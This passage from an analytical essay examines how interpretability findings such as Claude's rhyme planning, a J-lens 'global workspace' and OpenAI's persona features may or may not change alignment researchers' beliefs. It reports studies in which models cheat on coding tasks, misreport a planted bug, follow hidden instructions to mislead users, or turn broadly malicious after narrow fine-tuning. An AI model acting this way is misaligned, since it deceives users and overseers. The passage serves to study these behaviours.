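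None of the seven functions indicates that a cited result changed the researchers' minds. Motivation comes closest, but even a result that everyone involved expected can motivate a project.

A citing sentence can also mislead when read alone. In one of Jurgens and colleagues' examples, a sentence describes ImageNet, a large database of images, and looks like background, but the sentence before it shows that the researchers had built their own dataset on ImageNet. Authors may also praise a work in one sentence and criticise it in the next.

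A newer difficulty is that AI-written text may cite earlier work less critically. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid each citing sentence in 1,746 papers from 2025 language-processing conferences and had six AI models write replacements. In the original sentences, 19% of citations were critical, meaning that they disagreed with the cited work or contrasted it with the authors' own. In the replacements, the share was 11% to 17%, depending on the model. When the original citation was critical, the replacement was also critical only 35% to 51% of the time.

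The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they were given little more than the paper's title and the neighbouring sentences. That often wasn't enough to identify which of the paper's results justified a criticism. Still, if researchers let a model draft their literature review, a favourable citation may be weak evidence of their own opinion.

### Where alignment researchers publish

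Most citation databases cover academic papers, but much of the debate about alignment happens elsewhere. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 alignment preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints. A database of papers would therefore miss many discussions in which researchers explain how hard they think alignment is. Papers may also fail to credit ideas from forum posts because, according to the post *Citability of Lesswrong and the Alignment Forum*, there is no easy way to cite them in academic papers.

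Some laboratories publish important findings only on their own websites, as Anthropic did with its study of Claude's rhymes. Work can also exist in several versions. Turner's team described its maze experiments in a forum post in March 2023 and in a preprint that October, which listed a different first author. A count of citations to only one version would be too low.

Researchers also disagree about who deserves credit. In a 2024 comment on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner wrote that people had given too little credit to that work and to his team's later experiments on steering GPT-2, and he asked them to cite both. If he is right, citation counts understate the influence of his work. But citations made because he asked would raise the counts without anyone having changed their mind.

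### What existing citation studies cover

Nobody appears to have used citations to study whether interpretability findings changed alignment researchers' beliefs. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) measured the field's growth. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers form two largely separate communities.

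The closest study is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024). They built a network of 185,384 papers around two language-processing conferences and surveyed 138 people in the field. They defined interpretability broadly, to include any work meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave. They found that most citations of these papers came from outside interpretability, and that the most influential ones were usually cited as background. Of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work, according to the database's automatic labels.

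The survey results are more favourable. Among respondents who didn't work on interpretability, 65% said it had changed their mental models of what AI models can and can't do, compared with 77% of those who worked on it. These answers are the closest thing to a measurement of belief change, but they don't show which findings changed which beliefs, or by how much. The respondents were volunteers, and few are likely to have had a record of their earlier beliefs. Mosbach and colleagues also left forum posts and laboratory websites out of their citation network, though some respondents mentioned such sources.

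### A procedure for one finding

A more useful study would follow a single finding and compare what people wrote before and after it:

1. Write down what the finding showed and when it became public.
2. Collect every passage that cites, links to or names it in alignment papers, forum posts and laboratory reports. Also collect texts on the same subject that don't mention it, since neglect was the main problem in Greenberg's case.
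3. Read each passage in context and code the finding's role as background, support for an earlier claim, a challenge to an earlier claim, or a reason for a design choice. Note separately whether the writer disputes the finding or helped to produce it.
4. Have a second person code the passages independently.
5. Find what the same authors wrote about the subject before the finding, and compare it with what they wrote afterwards.

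The two coders will often agree by chance because so many citations are background. Suppose they give the same code to 80 of 100 passages, and each of them codes 70 as background and 10 in each of the other categories. If they had assigned these codes at random, they would still have agreed on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of passages. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

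Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For comparison, the AI model that labelled citations for Liu and colleagues scored 0.60 against the majority view of three human annotators.

### Four citations of the rhyming result

Claude's rhyme planning is a convenient example. The sample is four hand-picked passages, taken from *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), *What's the plan?*, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) and the online comment from a reader who was shocked that Anthropic's team had not expected planning. They are only an illustration and can't show how researchers in general responded.

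| Text | How it uses the finding | Code |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Uses Claude's couplet as the motivating example for a definition of planning | Reason for a design choice |
| *What's the plan?* | Studies rhyming "as suggested by the pioneering case study" | Reason for a design choice |
| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Treats rhyming as the cleanest published test of planning and tries the experiment on other models | Reason for a design choice; disputes how widely the finding holds |
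| Reader's comment | Argues that models since GPT-2 have rhymed too well not to plan | Support for an earlier claim |

The third text shows why coders need to read beyond the citing sentence. Its statement that Anthropic's researchers "report evidence for planning" looks like background on its own. But the paper then describes an experiment in which its researchers pushed openly available models towards a new rhyming word throughout a line. The word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them, and the rhyme never changed. These models were far smaller than Claude, so the result casts doubt on how widely the finding applies, not on the finding itself.

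I left out *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* because Emmanuel Ameisen worked on both that paper and the original study. When researchers build on their own work, we learn little about whether it persuaded anyone else.

No text in the sample uses the finding to challenge an earlier claim. Outside the sample, the Time news article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* uses it to challenge the "conventional wisdom" that models are just sophisticated autocomplete, a view it attributes to unnamed other people. Alignment researchers can also challenge views they never held, so a citation coded as a challenge is evidence of belief change only if its writer used to hold the view being challenged.

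The three papers suggest that the finding influenced which experiments some researchers ran. Like a change of agenda, this is weaker evidence about their beliefs. Rhyming is a good test because everyone knows where the planned word has to go, so a researcher could choose it whether or not they expected to find planning.

The fifth step is still missing, because none of the four passages comes with a dated record of what its writer thought before. The reader's comment implies a long-held view, but that impression could come from hindsight. The participant in the 2023 debate, by contrast, was already on record as expecting something like planning. If that person now cited the rhyming result in support of the same claim, it would be a clear example of confirmation.

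### Which patterns would suggest belief change?

A finding probably served mainly as confirmation if most people who cite it already held the view it supports and cite it for claims they made just as confidently before. It more likely changed beliefs if former doubters cite it when they accept a claim, or if former believers cite it when they withdraw or narrow one. A new distinction in an author's writing can also be a sign of changed beliefs if it follows from the finding.

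These patterns mean little without a comparison group. Suppose 100 researchers had written about planning in language models before the rhyming result, of whom 60 thought models planned and 40 doubted it. If 30 of the believers and 4 of the doubters cite the finding, believers make up 88% of those who cite it but 60% of the whole group, so the finding has circulated mostly among people who already agreed with it. If 15 believers and 10 doubters had cited it instead, believers would still be most of those citing it, but only because their view was common to begin with.

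The doubters who never cite the finding matter too. Suppose 3 of the 4 who cited it now accept that models plan, but so do 12 of the 36 who didn't. Something else, such as experience with more capable models, may have persuaded those 12, and it could have persuaded the other 3 as well. Those 3 may then have cited the rhyming result because it fitted what they already believed.

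## How do existing theories absorb new findings?

People who hold a theory can nearly always make a new result fit it. Sometimes they learn something because they have to make the theory more exact or give up part of it, but sometimes they only make it harder to refute. Both may have happened with two well-known interpretability findings, a "global workspace" in Claude and "misaligned persona" features in OpenAI's models.

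### Blaming the side assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction also relies on other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If the predicted result fails to appear, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

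Blaming a side assumption is often reasonable. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that a model represents a certain concept and 60% confident that their method of looking for it works. A working method gives the right answer, and a broken one is no better than a coin flip. If the search finds nothing, by Bayes' rule the researcher's confidence in the method should fall from 60% to 23%, but their confidence that the model represents the concept should fall only from 90% to 69%. If two further searches with new methods of the same quality also fail, that confidence should drop to 12%, so a researcher who blames the method each time and stays at 90% is ignoring evidence.

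In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists could protect a theory's central claims by changing its side assumptions, as long as the change predicted something new and the prediction came true. For example, when Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the irregularity.

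Elie Zahar, another philosopher, argued in 1973 that a theory also earns credit for explaining a known fact if nobody built the theory to fit it, as when Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit. Lakatos accepted that a theory might recover after a long bad period, so his test can't determine when to give up on one, but it can be used to judge changes to it. For example, Turner's team could add goals to shard theory after watching the mouse, but the extra goals would pass Lakatos's test only if they predicted the mouse's behaviour in new mazes.

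### Opposite conclusions from the same studies

For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half the students read that the first study showed a deterrent effect and the second showed the reverse. For the other half, the researchers swapped the results.

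Supporters and opponents each judged the study that agreed with them to be better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, each group said its views had become stronger.

Lord and colleagues accepted that it can be sensible to doubt a surprising study. The mistake is to discount contrary evidence because of a belief and then count the remaining evidence as new support for that belief. Suppose one study favours deterrence by a likelihood ratio of 3 and another counts against it by the same ratio, so they cancel out. A supporter who starts at 80% and treats the unfavourable ratio as only 1.5 ends at 89%. An opponent who starts at 20% and treats the favourable ratio as only 1.5 ends at 11%.

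In a follow-up, *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston found that telling students to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but asking them how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite did help. Conservation of expected evidence suggests much the same question.

Later research gives stronger support to the finding that people judge evidence in a biased way than to the finding that their views harden. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that views hardened when they asked people whether their views had changed, but not when they compared attitudes measured before and after. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides tended to shift their views in the direction of the evidence they read. So we should expect alignment researchers to judge results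 they like too generously, but still to be influenced by results they don't like.

### A workspace in the brain and in Claude

Global workspace theory is an account of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems, so that the person can talk about it and reason with it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a version that makes predictions about neurons. One prediction is that a noticeable stimulus causes "ignition", in which brain activity jumps into a widespread, sustained pattern about a quarter of a second later, whereas the response to a slightly weaker stimulus dies away. Another is that the workspace can hold very little information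 at once.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that Anthropic's Claude models have something similar to a global workspace. They studied only how Claude uses information and took no position on whether it has experiences.

They started from reportability, the sign of awareness that neuroscientists use most. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, it measures how a tiny change in the activations would change the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. It then averages the result over 1,000 passages:

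J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The model already has a matrix, W, that turns its final activations into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Multiplying W by J gives one direction per token. If we leave out a rescaling step, WJh gives each token a score for how strongly the activations in h dispose the model to say it.

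Averaging removes patterns that lead to a word only in unusual circumstances. Suppose strengthening one pattern changes the score for "spider" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 in three passages, while strengthening another changes it by 0.9, −0.4 and −0.5. The averages are 0.4 and 0, so the J-lens picks out the first pattern but not the second.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that one can build from a few of these directions. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's activations.

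### Which tests could have failed?

When the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. This only weakly supports the theory, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their influence on what Claude says. But they had not selected for the four other properties that the theory gives a workspace.

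| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control on request | Ask Claude to think about citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" topped the J-lens list at several layers |
| Internal reasoning | Swap an unspoken step in a question, such as "spider" for "ant" | The answer changed as expected in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents | Across all such swaps, 76 of 192 answers changed as expected, or 101 with a stronger edit |
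| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while Claude reads a Spanish passage | Claude called the language French but continued the passage in Spanish |

The reasoning result is the most convincing. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude normally answers 8, but after the swap it answered 6. This could easily have failed, because the pattern that makes a model likely to say "spider" need not be the one it uses to work out the number of legs. The team also derived patterns for such hidden steps without the J-lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers prevented the remainder from acting through the J-space, swapping it changed 6% of answers.

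The evidence for control is weaker than the citrus example suggests. Merely mentioning a concept put it in the J-space almost as often as asking Claude to think about it did. Telling Claude not to think about the concept did little to keep it out, although calling it irrelevant worked better.

Number words did worst in the test of flexible use. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the J-lens may have found the wrong directions for them. Either explanation would protect the theory. They did find independent support for the idea that the J-lens misses some of the workspace, which is the kind of support Lakatos wanted for such defenses. Their "template lens" for whole words kept working on concepts that take several tokens, where the J-lens did much worse. But the number words already had J-lens directions, so the template lens results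 don't explain why those swaps failed.

Selectivity risks becoming true by definition. The theory implies that automatic tasks bypass the workspace, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. They also admit that they can't predict which tasks will need it. When they removed the strongest J-space content, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero while scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed, which fits the theory. But scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, even though they list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks. They group TriviaQA with tasks that require a model to recall or write something based on what it has inferred. That distinction is plausible, but it would also be easy to draw after seeing the scores.

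### A training method as a prediction

Gurnee and colleagues also used the theory to make a new prediction that if Claude reasons with patterns for things it might say, changing what it would say when interrupted should change how it acts when nobody interrupts. They took thousands of half-finished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with a reflection based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude. They trained it only on these reflections and never asked for one in the later tests.

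Haiku became more honest in two tests. The first cast it as an agent that had failed to find a software bug, had planted one instead, and had to report its progress. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the planted bug as real. In the second test, where hidden instructions told it to mislead users, its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

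Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" also became more common in the J-space. Removing 176 directions of this kind raised the trained model's score on the first test back to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. On the second test, removing 63 directions undid only part of the improvement.

The prediction came true, but it could also have followed from other theories. Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work publicly, wrote in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that various ideas about how language models think could have motivated the method, so its success was little evidence for this one. That seems right, since teaching a model to write about honesty might make it more honest on almost any account. If success had a 90% chance under the workspace theory and a 70% chance under a rival, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. The removal experiment is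 more specific because it locates the effect in the J-space, but any theory in which a model represents honesty internally would predict something similar.

### What the neuroscientists made of it

Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's creators. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" because it provides a version of their theory that researchers can test in detail, but they also listed what was missing.

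They exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in May and June 2026, and they note in their commentary that Anthropic's report changed during that time, partly in response to their queries. They set their discussion of later results in a different typeface, so a reader can compare what they wrote before and after those results.

Ignition was one of the missing signatures. The proposed test was to show a model a stimulus at different strengths and check whether the J-space switched on suddenly while earlier layers responded gradually. It also involved checking whether a borderline stimulus would produce one clear response or the other, rather than something in between.

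Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test. They blended the input patterns for two countries in varying proportions and inserted the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space starts to carry meaningful content, the activations switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. For blends near the switching point, which country the activations represented depended on the sentence.

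Dehaene and Naccache described the expected pattern before discussing this result, so their description deserves some credit as a prediction. But the result doesn't clearly favour their theory. The switch was only slightly less sharp in the activations as a whole than in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. Someone who knew that work could have predicted the result without any theory of consciousness. The commentary still includes the statement that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", despite the new evidence.

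### From 25 concepts to a few ideas

The J-space also seemed too large. To measure its capacity, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed activations from J-lens directions, adding directions until the next one helped no more than a random one would. They typically needed about 25, whereas most estimates of human working memory are 3 or 4 items. Dehaene and Naccache suggested that the method inflated the number, because several directions might correspond to words describing the same object or scene.

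A further experiment supported them. Claude read lists of 80 words, and the team checked which ones ranked highly in the J-lens after each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked highly at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. The total stayed flat as the list grew. When the words were all animals, nearly the whole list ranked highly once Claude had read the first few, including animals it had not read yet. The J-space was evidently representing the category rather than storing each animal. If the list then switched to colours, the animals soon disappeared. Dehaene and Naccache now describe the contents of the J-space as a small number of coherent ideas.

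This is a refinement in one respect. Unrelated words did not accumulate in the J-space, as they could have if the 25 directions had stood for 25 separate ideas. Its contents also changed suddenly when the topic changed, as one would expect of a workspace.

The match with human capacity is less impressive, because nobody had said beforehand which numbers to compare. For people, Dehaene and Naccache say that working memory holds 3 or 4 items, but they also describe the workspace as attending to one representation at a time. For Claude, there are three figures: 25 directions, six unrelated words across layers, and one or two at a single layer. With so many possible comparisons, one was likely to look close.

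The experiment's result could also be explained without a limit on capacity. Claude had no reason to keep the words in mind, and a language model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, so old words may leave the J-space when they are no longer useful. A better test would be to ask Claude to use many unrelated items at once. Gurnee and colleagues came closer to this test and found that Claude could hold two concepts in mind at once but had trouble representing one while doing multi-step arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache call that effect moderate and say it is still unclear whether Claude's limits resemble human ones.

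### Loops, layers and rival theories

The brain's workspace relies on loops that keep activity going, but Claude processes each token in a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but suggest that successive layers might play the role of successive moments in the brain, and that a model forms a loop when it reads its own output. Their theory also predicts specialised neurons with long connections, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. They think this second difference matters to neuroscience but is largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious. They don't say what result would count against either adjustment.

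In 2017, before Claude existed, Dehaene and two colleagues argued in *Science* that consciousness in a machine would consist of making information globally available and monitoring itself. To their credit, then, they did not invent a computational version of the theory to accommodate Claude. They thought that the machines of the time mostly did the kind of processing that is unconscious in people. Dehaene's view of consciousness has not changed since, though his view of machines may have changed considerably, as the machines themselves have.

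Rival theories can also absorb the finding. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if the system also represents itself as having it. According to attention schema theory, reports of experience come from a simplified model of one's own attention. Gurnee and colleagues find partial support for both in words such as "thinking" and "focused", which appear in the J-space alongside whatever Claude is thinking about. In recurrent processing theory, consciousness requires loops, which seems to rule it out in a system like Claude. But Gurnee and colleagues suggest that what matters may be the number of processing steps, which a deep network also has. If each theory explains the finding about equally well, the finding gives us little reason to prefer one over another.

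The neuroscientists' other proposals are more promising because they led to new experiments. In one, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the early J-space layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. This fits the theory's claim that people need conscious control to suppress an automatic response. In another experiment, Claude learned that the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space hurt its predictions only when other words separated the two. The commentary gives no result for a third proposal, a test that neuroscientists use on patients with impaired consciousness.

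This collaboration produced better tests, but the neuroscientists' questions also influenced which experiments Anthropic reported, so the report and the commentary don't count as two independent endorsements.

### Replications and a sceptic

In his review, Nanda separates the claim that models have a kind of working memory from the claim that it resembles a global workspace. He found the evidence for the first overwhelming but needed little persuading, since a model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate results somewhere. He gave no strong opinion on the second. He wrote that the workspace theory had seemed to make some useful predictions, but that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact.

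Nanda's team also tried the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model. He reports that the core claims held up, but the details are mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Asking the model to hold something in mind | Moderate success |
| Finding hidden steps in multilingual and misspelled text | Success |
| Redirecting multi-step factual recall | Some effect, but swapping the answer directly worked better |
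| Finding hidden steps in poetry and arithmetic | Failure |

Nanda suggests that the failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model, and that the recall questions were too easy. These are the kind of side assumptions Duhem described. They may well be right, and researchers could test them by asking a stronger open model harder questions. *J-Space*, an independent explainer on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

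His team also found that some Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-space when it read ambiguous text, such as a pun or the start of a poem. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a model may represent what it is about to do with a sentence as well as what the sentence is about, a hypothesis that nobody on either team seems to have started with.

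The neuroscientist Erik Hoel was much less impressed. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, he argues that Anthropic reduced workspace theory to reportability and then found it by looking for reportable things. He reads ignition as just a model settling on an interpretation, and broadcasting as just later layers using reportable information. He had warned in earlier writing that workspace theories could become trivial in this way, so the finding confirmed his beliefs as well.

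Two later papers support a plainer reading of the J-lens, one that doesn't need a theory of consciousness. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives it as an average over the outputs a model anticipates. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) treats each direction as a mixture of the channels through which a layer most consistently affects later ones. But both papers describe the measuring tool, and don't explain why Claude uses the direction for "spider" to count legs. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning. It could easily have failed to if Claude had one representation for talking about spiders and another for working out facts about them.

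Hoel's objection about the layers has more support. By comparing J-lens directions across layers, Gurnee and colleagues divided Sonnet 4.5 into an early block, a workspace and an output block. Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models that found no such clear division, though he warns against relying on it too heavily. Nanda's team saw two or three overlapping bands where Qwen's workspace should have been. Gurnee and colleagues also say that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that looking at only a sample of layers made them appear sharper. So far, the evidence for three distinct blocks is stronger for Sonnet 4.5 than for language models in general.

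Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the findings "have changed our understanding of how Claude's mind works". It contrasts the new picture with "a chaotic jumble of numbers", but the company's interpretability researchers are unlikely to have believed that, since they had already found that Claude plans its rhymes. More believably, the team says in the full report that it had looked for reportable representations and was surprised to find that they also had the other properties. As with the rhymes, there is no dated record of what the team expected.

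### Villains or misgeneralisation?

The dispute over OpenAI's findings is about alignment itself. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field, such as health, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Broadly harmful behavior that follows narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

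The team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training. Several features that had become more active seemed to represent types of character. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made a harmful model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also largely undid the damage.

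In one online exchange, a commenter described emergent misalignment as a significant update to views common in AI safety several years earlier. The models behaved like cartoon villains, whereas many people had expected a misaligned AI to have strange, inscrutable goals. The commenter attributed this behavior to descriptions of malicious characters in the training text rather than to a badly designed reward. They also stressed that a little more training had easily reversed the problem.

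Another participant disagreed, and thought the main lesson was that developers can hardly predict or control how a model will generalise. They had always expected this, and said emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have predicted five years earlier. They thought fixing this failure would not prevent the next one.

The second participant's examples of what might go wrong were an AI that wants to manipulate its own reward, one that follows a strange moral principle, and one devoted to predicting text in some abstract sense. None is a cartoon villain, though they were meant only as illustrations. If narrow training could go wrong in 20 ways, someone who expects trouble but can't say what kind should give each way 5%. Someone who assigned the cartoon villain 50% would have given what happened ten times the probability.

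But it isn't clear that anyone did give it 50%. The idea that language models play characters was already around. The 2022 essay *Simulators* described them in similar terms, and *The Waluigi Effect* (2023) argued that training a model to be good might make its evil opposite easier to bring out. Neither gave a probability for any result of training a model on insecure code. A survey of researchers taken before the original narrow-training result was published is better evidence of what people expected. The second participant in the exchange made the related point that nobody had predicted this form of misgeneralisation, so people should be wary of an explanation that seems so convincing afterwards.

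The same caution applies to the general warning that training would not produce what developers wanted. The participant said this was the one thing people could know with almost full confidence. Someone who is already 98% sure of it can gain at most two percentage points of confidence from any result, so emergent misalignment can't be a major vindication. A prediction that training will go wrong somehow is also hard to refute unless the forecaster specifies how often and in what conditions.

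The two views are compatible because they concern different beliefs. The persona features are evidence about how models work inside, while the warning is about how hard alignment is. The features could make someone more or less worried about that difficulty. A failure that involves a recognisable character is easier to detect and reverse than an inscrutable one, but about 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to produce the failure in the original experiments, and the explanation came only after the behaviour had surprised people.

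Gurnee and colleagues add a little evidence for the persona view. They applied the J-lens to a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", most often when the researchers made the model start its answer with "I". The team suggests that the tendency may be tied to the model's identity. Nanda was not surprised that the J-lens had detected something, because he suspected that emergent misalignment has an easily visible direction. Both interpretations came after the result, so it is not a strong test of either.

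### Signs of learning

A result has informed a theory if the theory now rules out outcomes it used to allow. If the persona view is right, narrow training should cause broad harm mainly when the training examples suggest a bad character. In the original experiments, a model trained on the same insecure code did not become broadly harmful when the users in the training data had asked for the code for a security class. The persona view explains this well, and the general warning doesn't. A harder test would use examples that are wrong in an arbitrary way that fits no human character. If the model still acted like a villain, the result would cast serious doubt on the persona view. If it became strange in some other way, supporters of the general warning could fairly cite the result as support.

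It also helps to ask whether a verdict depended on the result. Dehaene and Naccache's praise for the "landmark" finding is in the ordinary typeface, so they had apparently written it before they saw the ignition test. If so, a smooth response in that test would probably have left their verdict unchanged, and the sharp response can't have contributed much to it either. They still made the theory easier to check by naming the test in advance. They could do the same for capacity by stating a number, for example by predicting that Claude will fail any task that requires it to use more than four unrelated items in a single step. Nanda or Hoel could choose the task.

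## How could belief change be measured directly?

Measuring belief change directly means asking people what they think before they see a result and again afterwards. Turner's maze questionnaire recorded people's views beforehand, but nobody appears to have asked both before and after an interpretability finding. Researchers have come closer with other kinds of results.

### Asking before publication

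Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, told 80,000 Hours that the team had run "a little survey" on whether people could predict the result. The team did not tell respondents that it already had a surprising finding, and they did not expect the result. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post by a separate team, adds that the respondents were experts, surveyed before Evans's team published the result.

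A survey that asks respondents to predict a result should not reveal that the result was surprising. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 90% chance that training a model to write insecure code will affect only its code, a 5% chance that it will make the model broadly malicious, and a 5% chance of some other surprise. Learning that the result was surprising rules out the first option and raises the probability of broad malice to 50%. The survey would then record a much better forecast than the respondent could have made without the hint.

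Evans gave no figures in the interview, so we can't tell how unlikely people thought the result was. A survey taken only beforehand can show that people didn't expect the result, but it can't show whether they changed their beliefs afterwards. Some may have read the paper and decided that the result was a quirk of one model. The finding was also behavioural, since the team trained models and read their answers. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey about the persona features that OpenAI later found inside such models.

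Economists have argued for making such surveys routine. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) pointed out that people often judge a result by how surprising it is, yet science has no systematic procedure for recording what researchers expected beforehand. They also wanted to reduce the bias against null results by comparing results with the average expert forecast instead of with zero. For example, if experts expect a new training method to halve a model's rate of deception and it has no effect, comparing the result with their forecast shows that the experiment revealed something they didn't expect, even though the method failed.

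Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a website set up to collect forecasts of study results. Researchers post a survey that takes 5 to 15 minutes, and most of the forecasters are other researchers. A research team can look at the forecasts before running its study and make sure to measure whatever forecasters are most unsure about.

### How predictable is AI research?

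A surprising result is less informative about people's beliefs if they can't predict results in their field at all. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 natural language processing researchers pairs of research ideas and asked which of the two had performed better in experiments. Five researchers voted on each of 45 pairs, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on earlier research outcomes and could search for papers was right 64.4% of the time.

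With so few pairs, the experts' true accuracy could easily be several points higher. It matters more that they hardly agreed with each other. The average expert sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people voting by coin flip would average 69%, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. The experts therefore had little shared belief on questions like these that a result could overturn.

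Experts may know when they are guessing. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts correctly predicted the outcomes of physics, biology and chemistry experiments about 20% of the time, and AI models did so 14% to 26% of the time. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% either way. So a survey should also ask people how predictable they think the result is. Those who called it predictable and were wrong probably held a mistaken belief, while those who knew they were guessing only learned something new.

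Newer AI models are better at forecasting some machine learning results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how 269 proposed changes would affect a system's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would go up or down for 82% of the changes, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes. All five models underestimated large effects. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that AI forecasts helped researchers decide which pretraining runs to continue, but gave no advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages where developers mostly try to align their models.

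The most relevant test is on emergent misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a description of a target model, a sample of its planned training data and a type of misbehaviour, such as flattery. The models had to predict whether the training would make that misbehaviour significantly more common. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on the scale used in the CHIVE study, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

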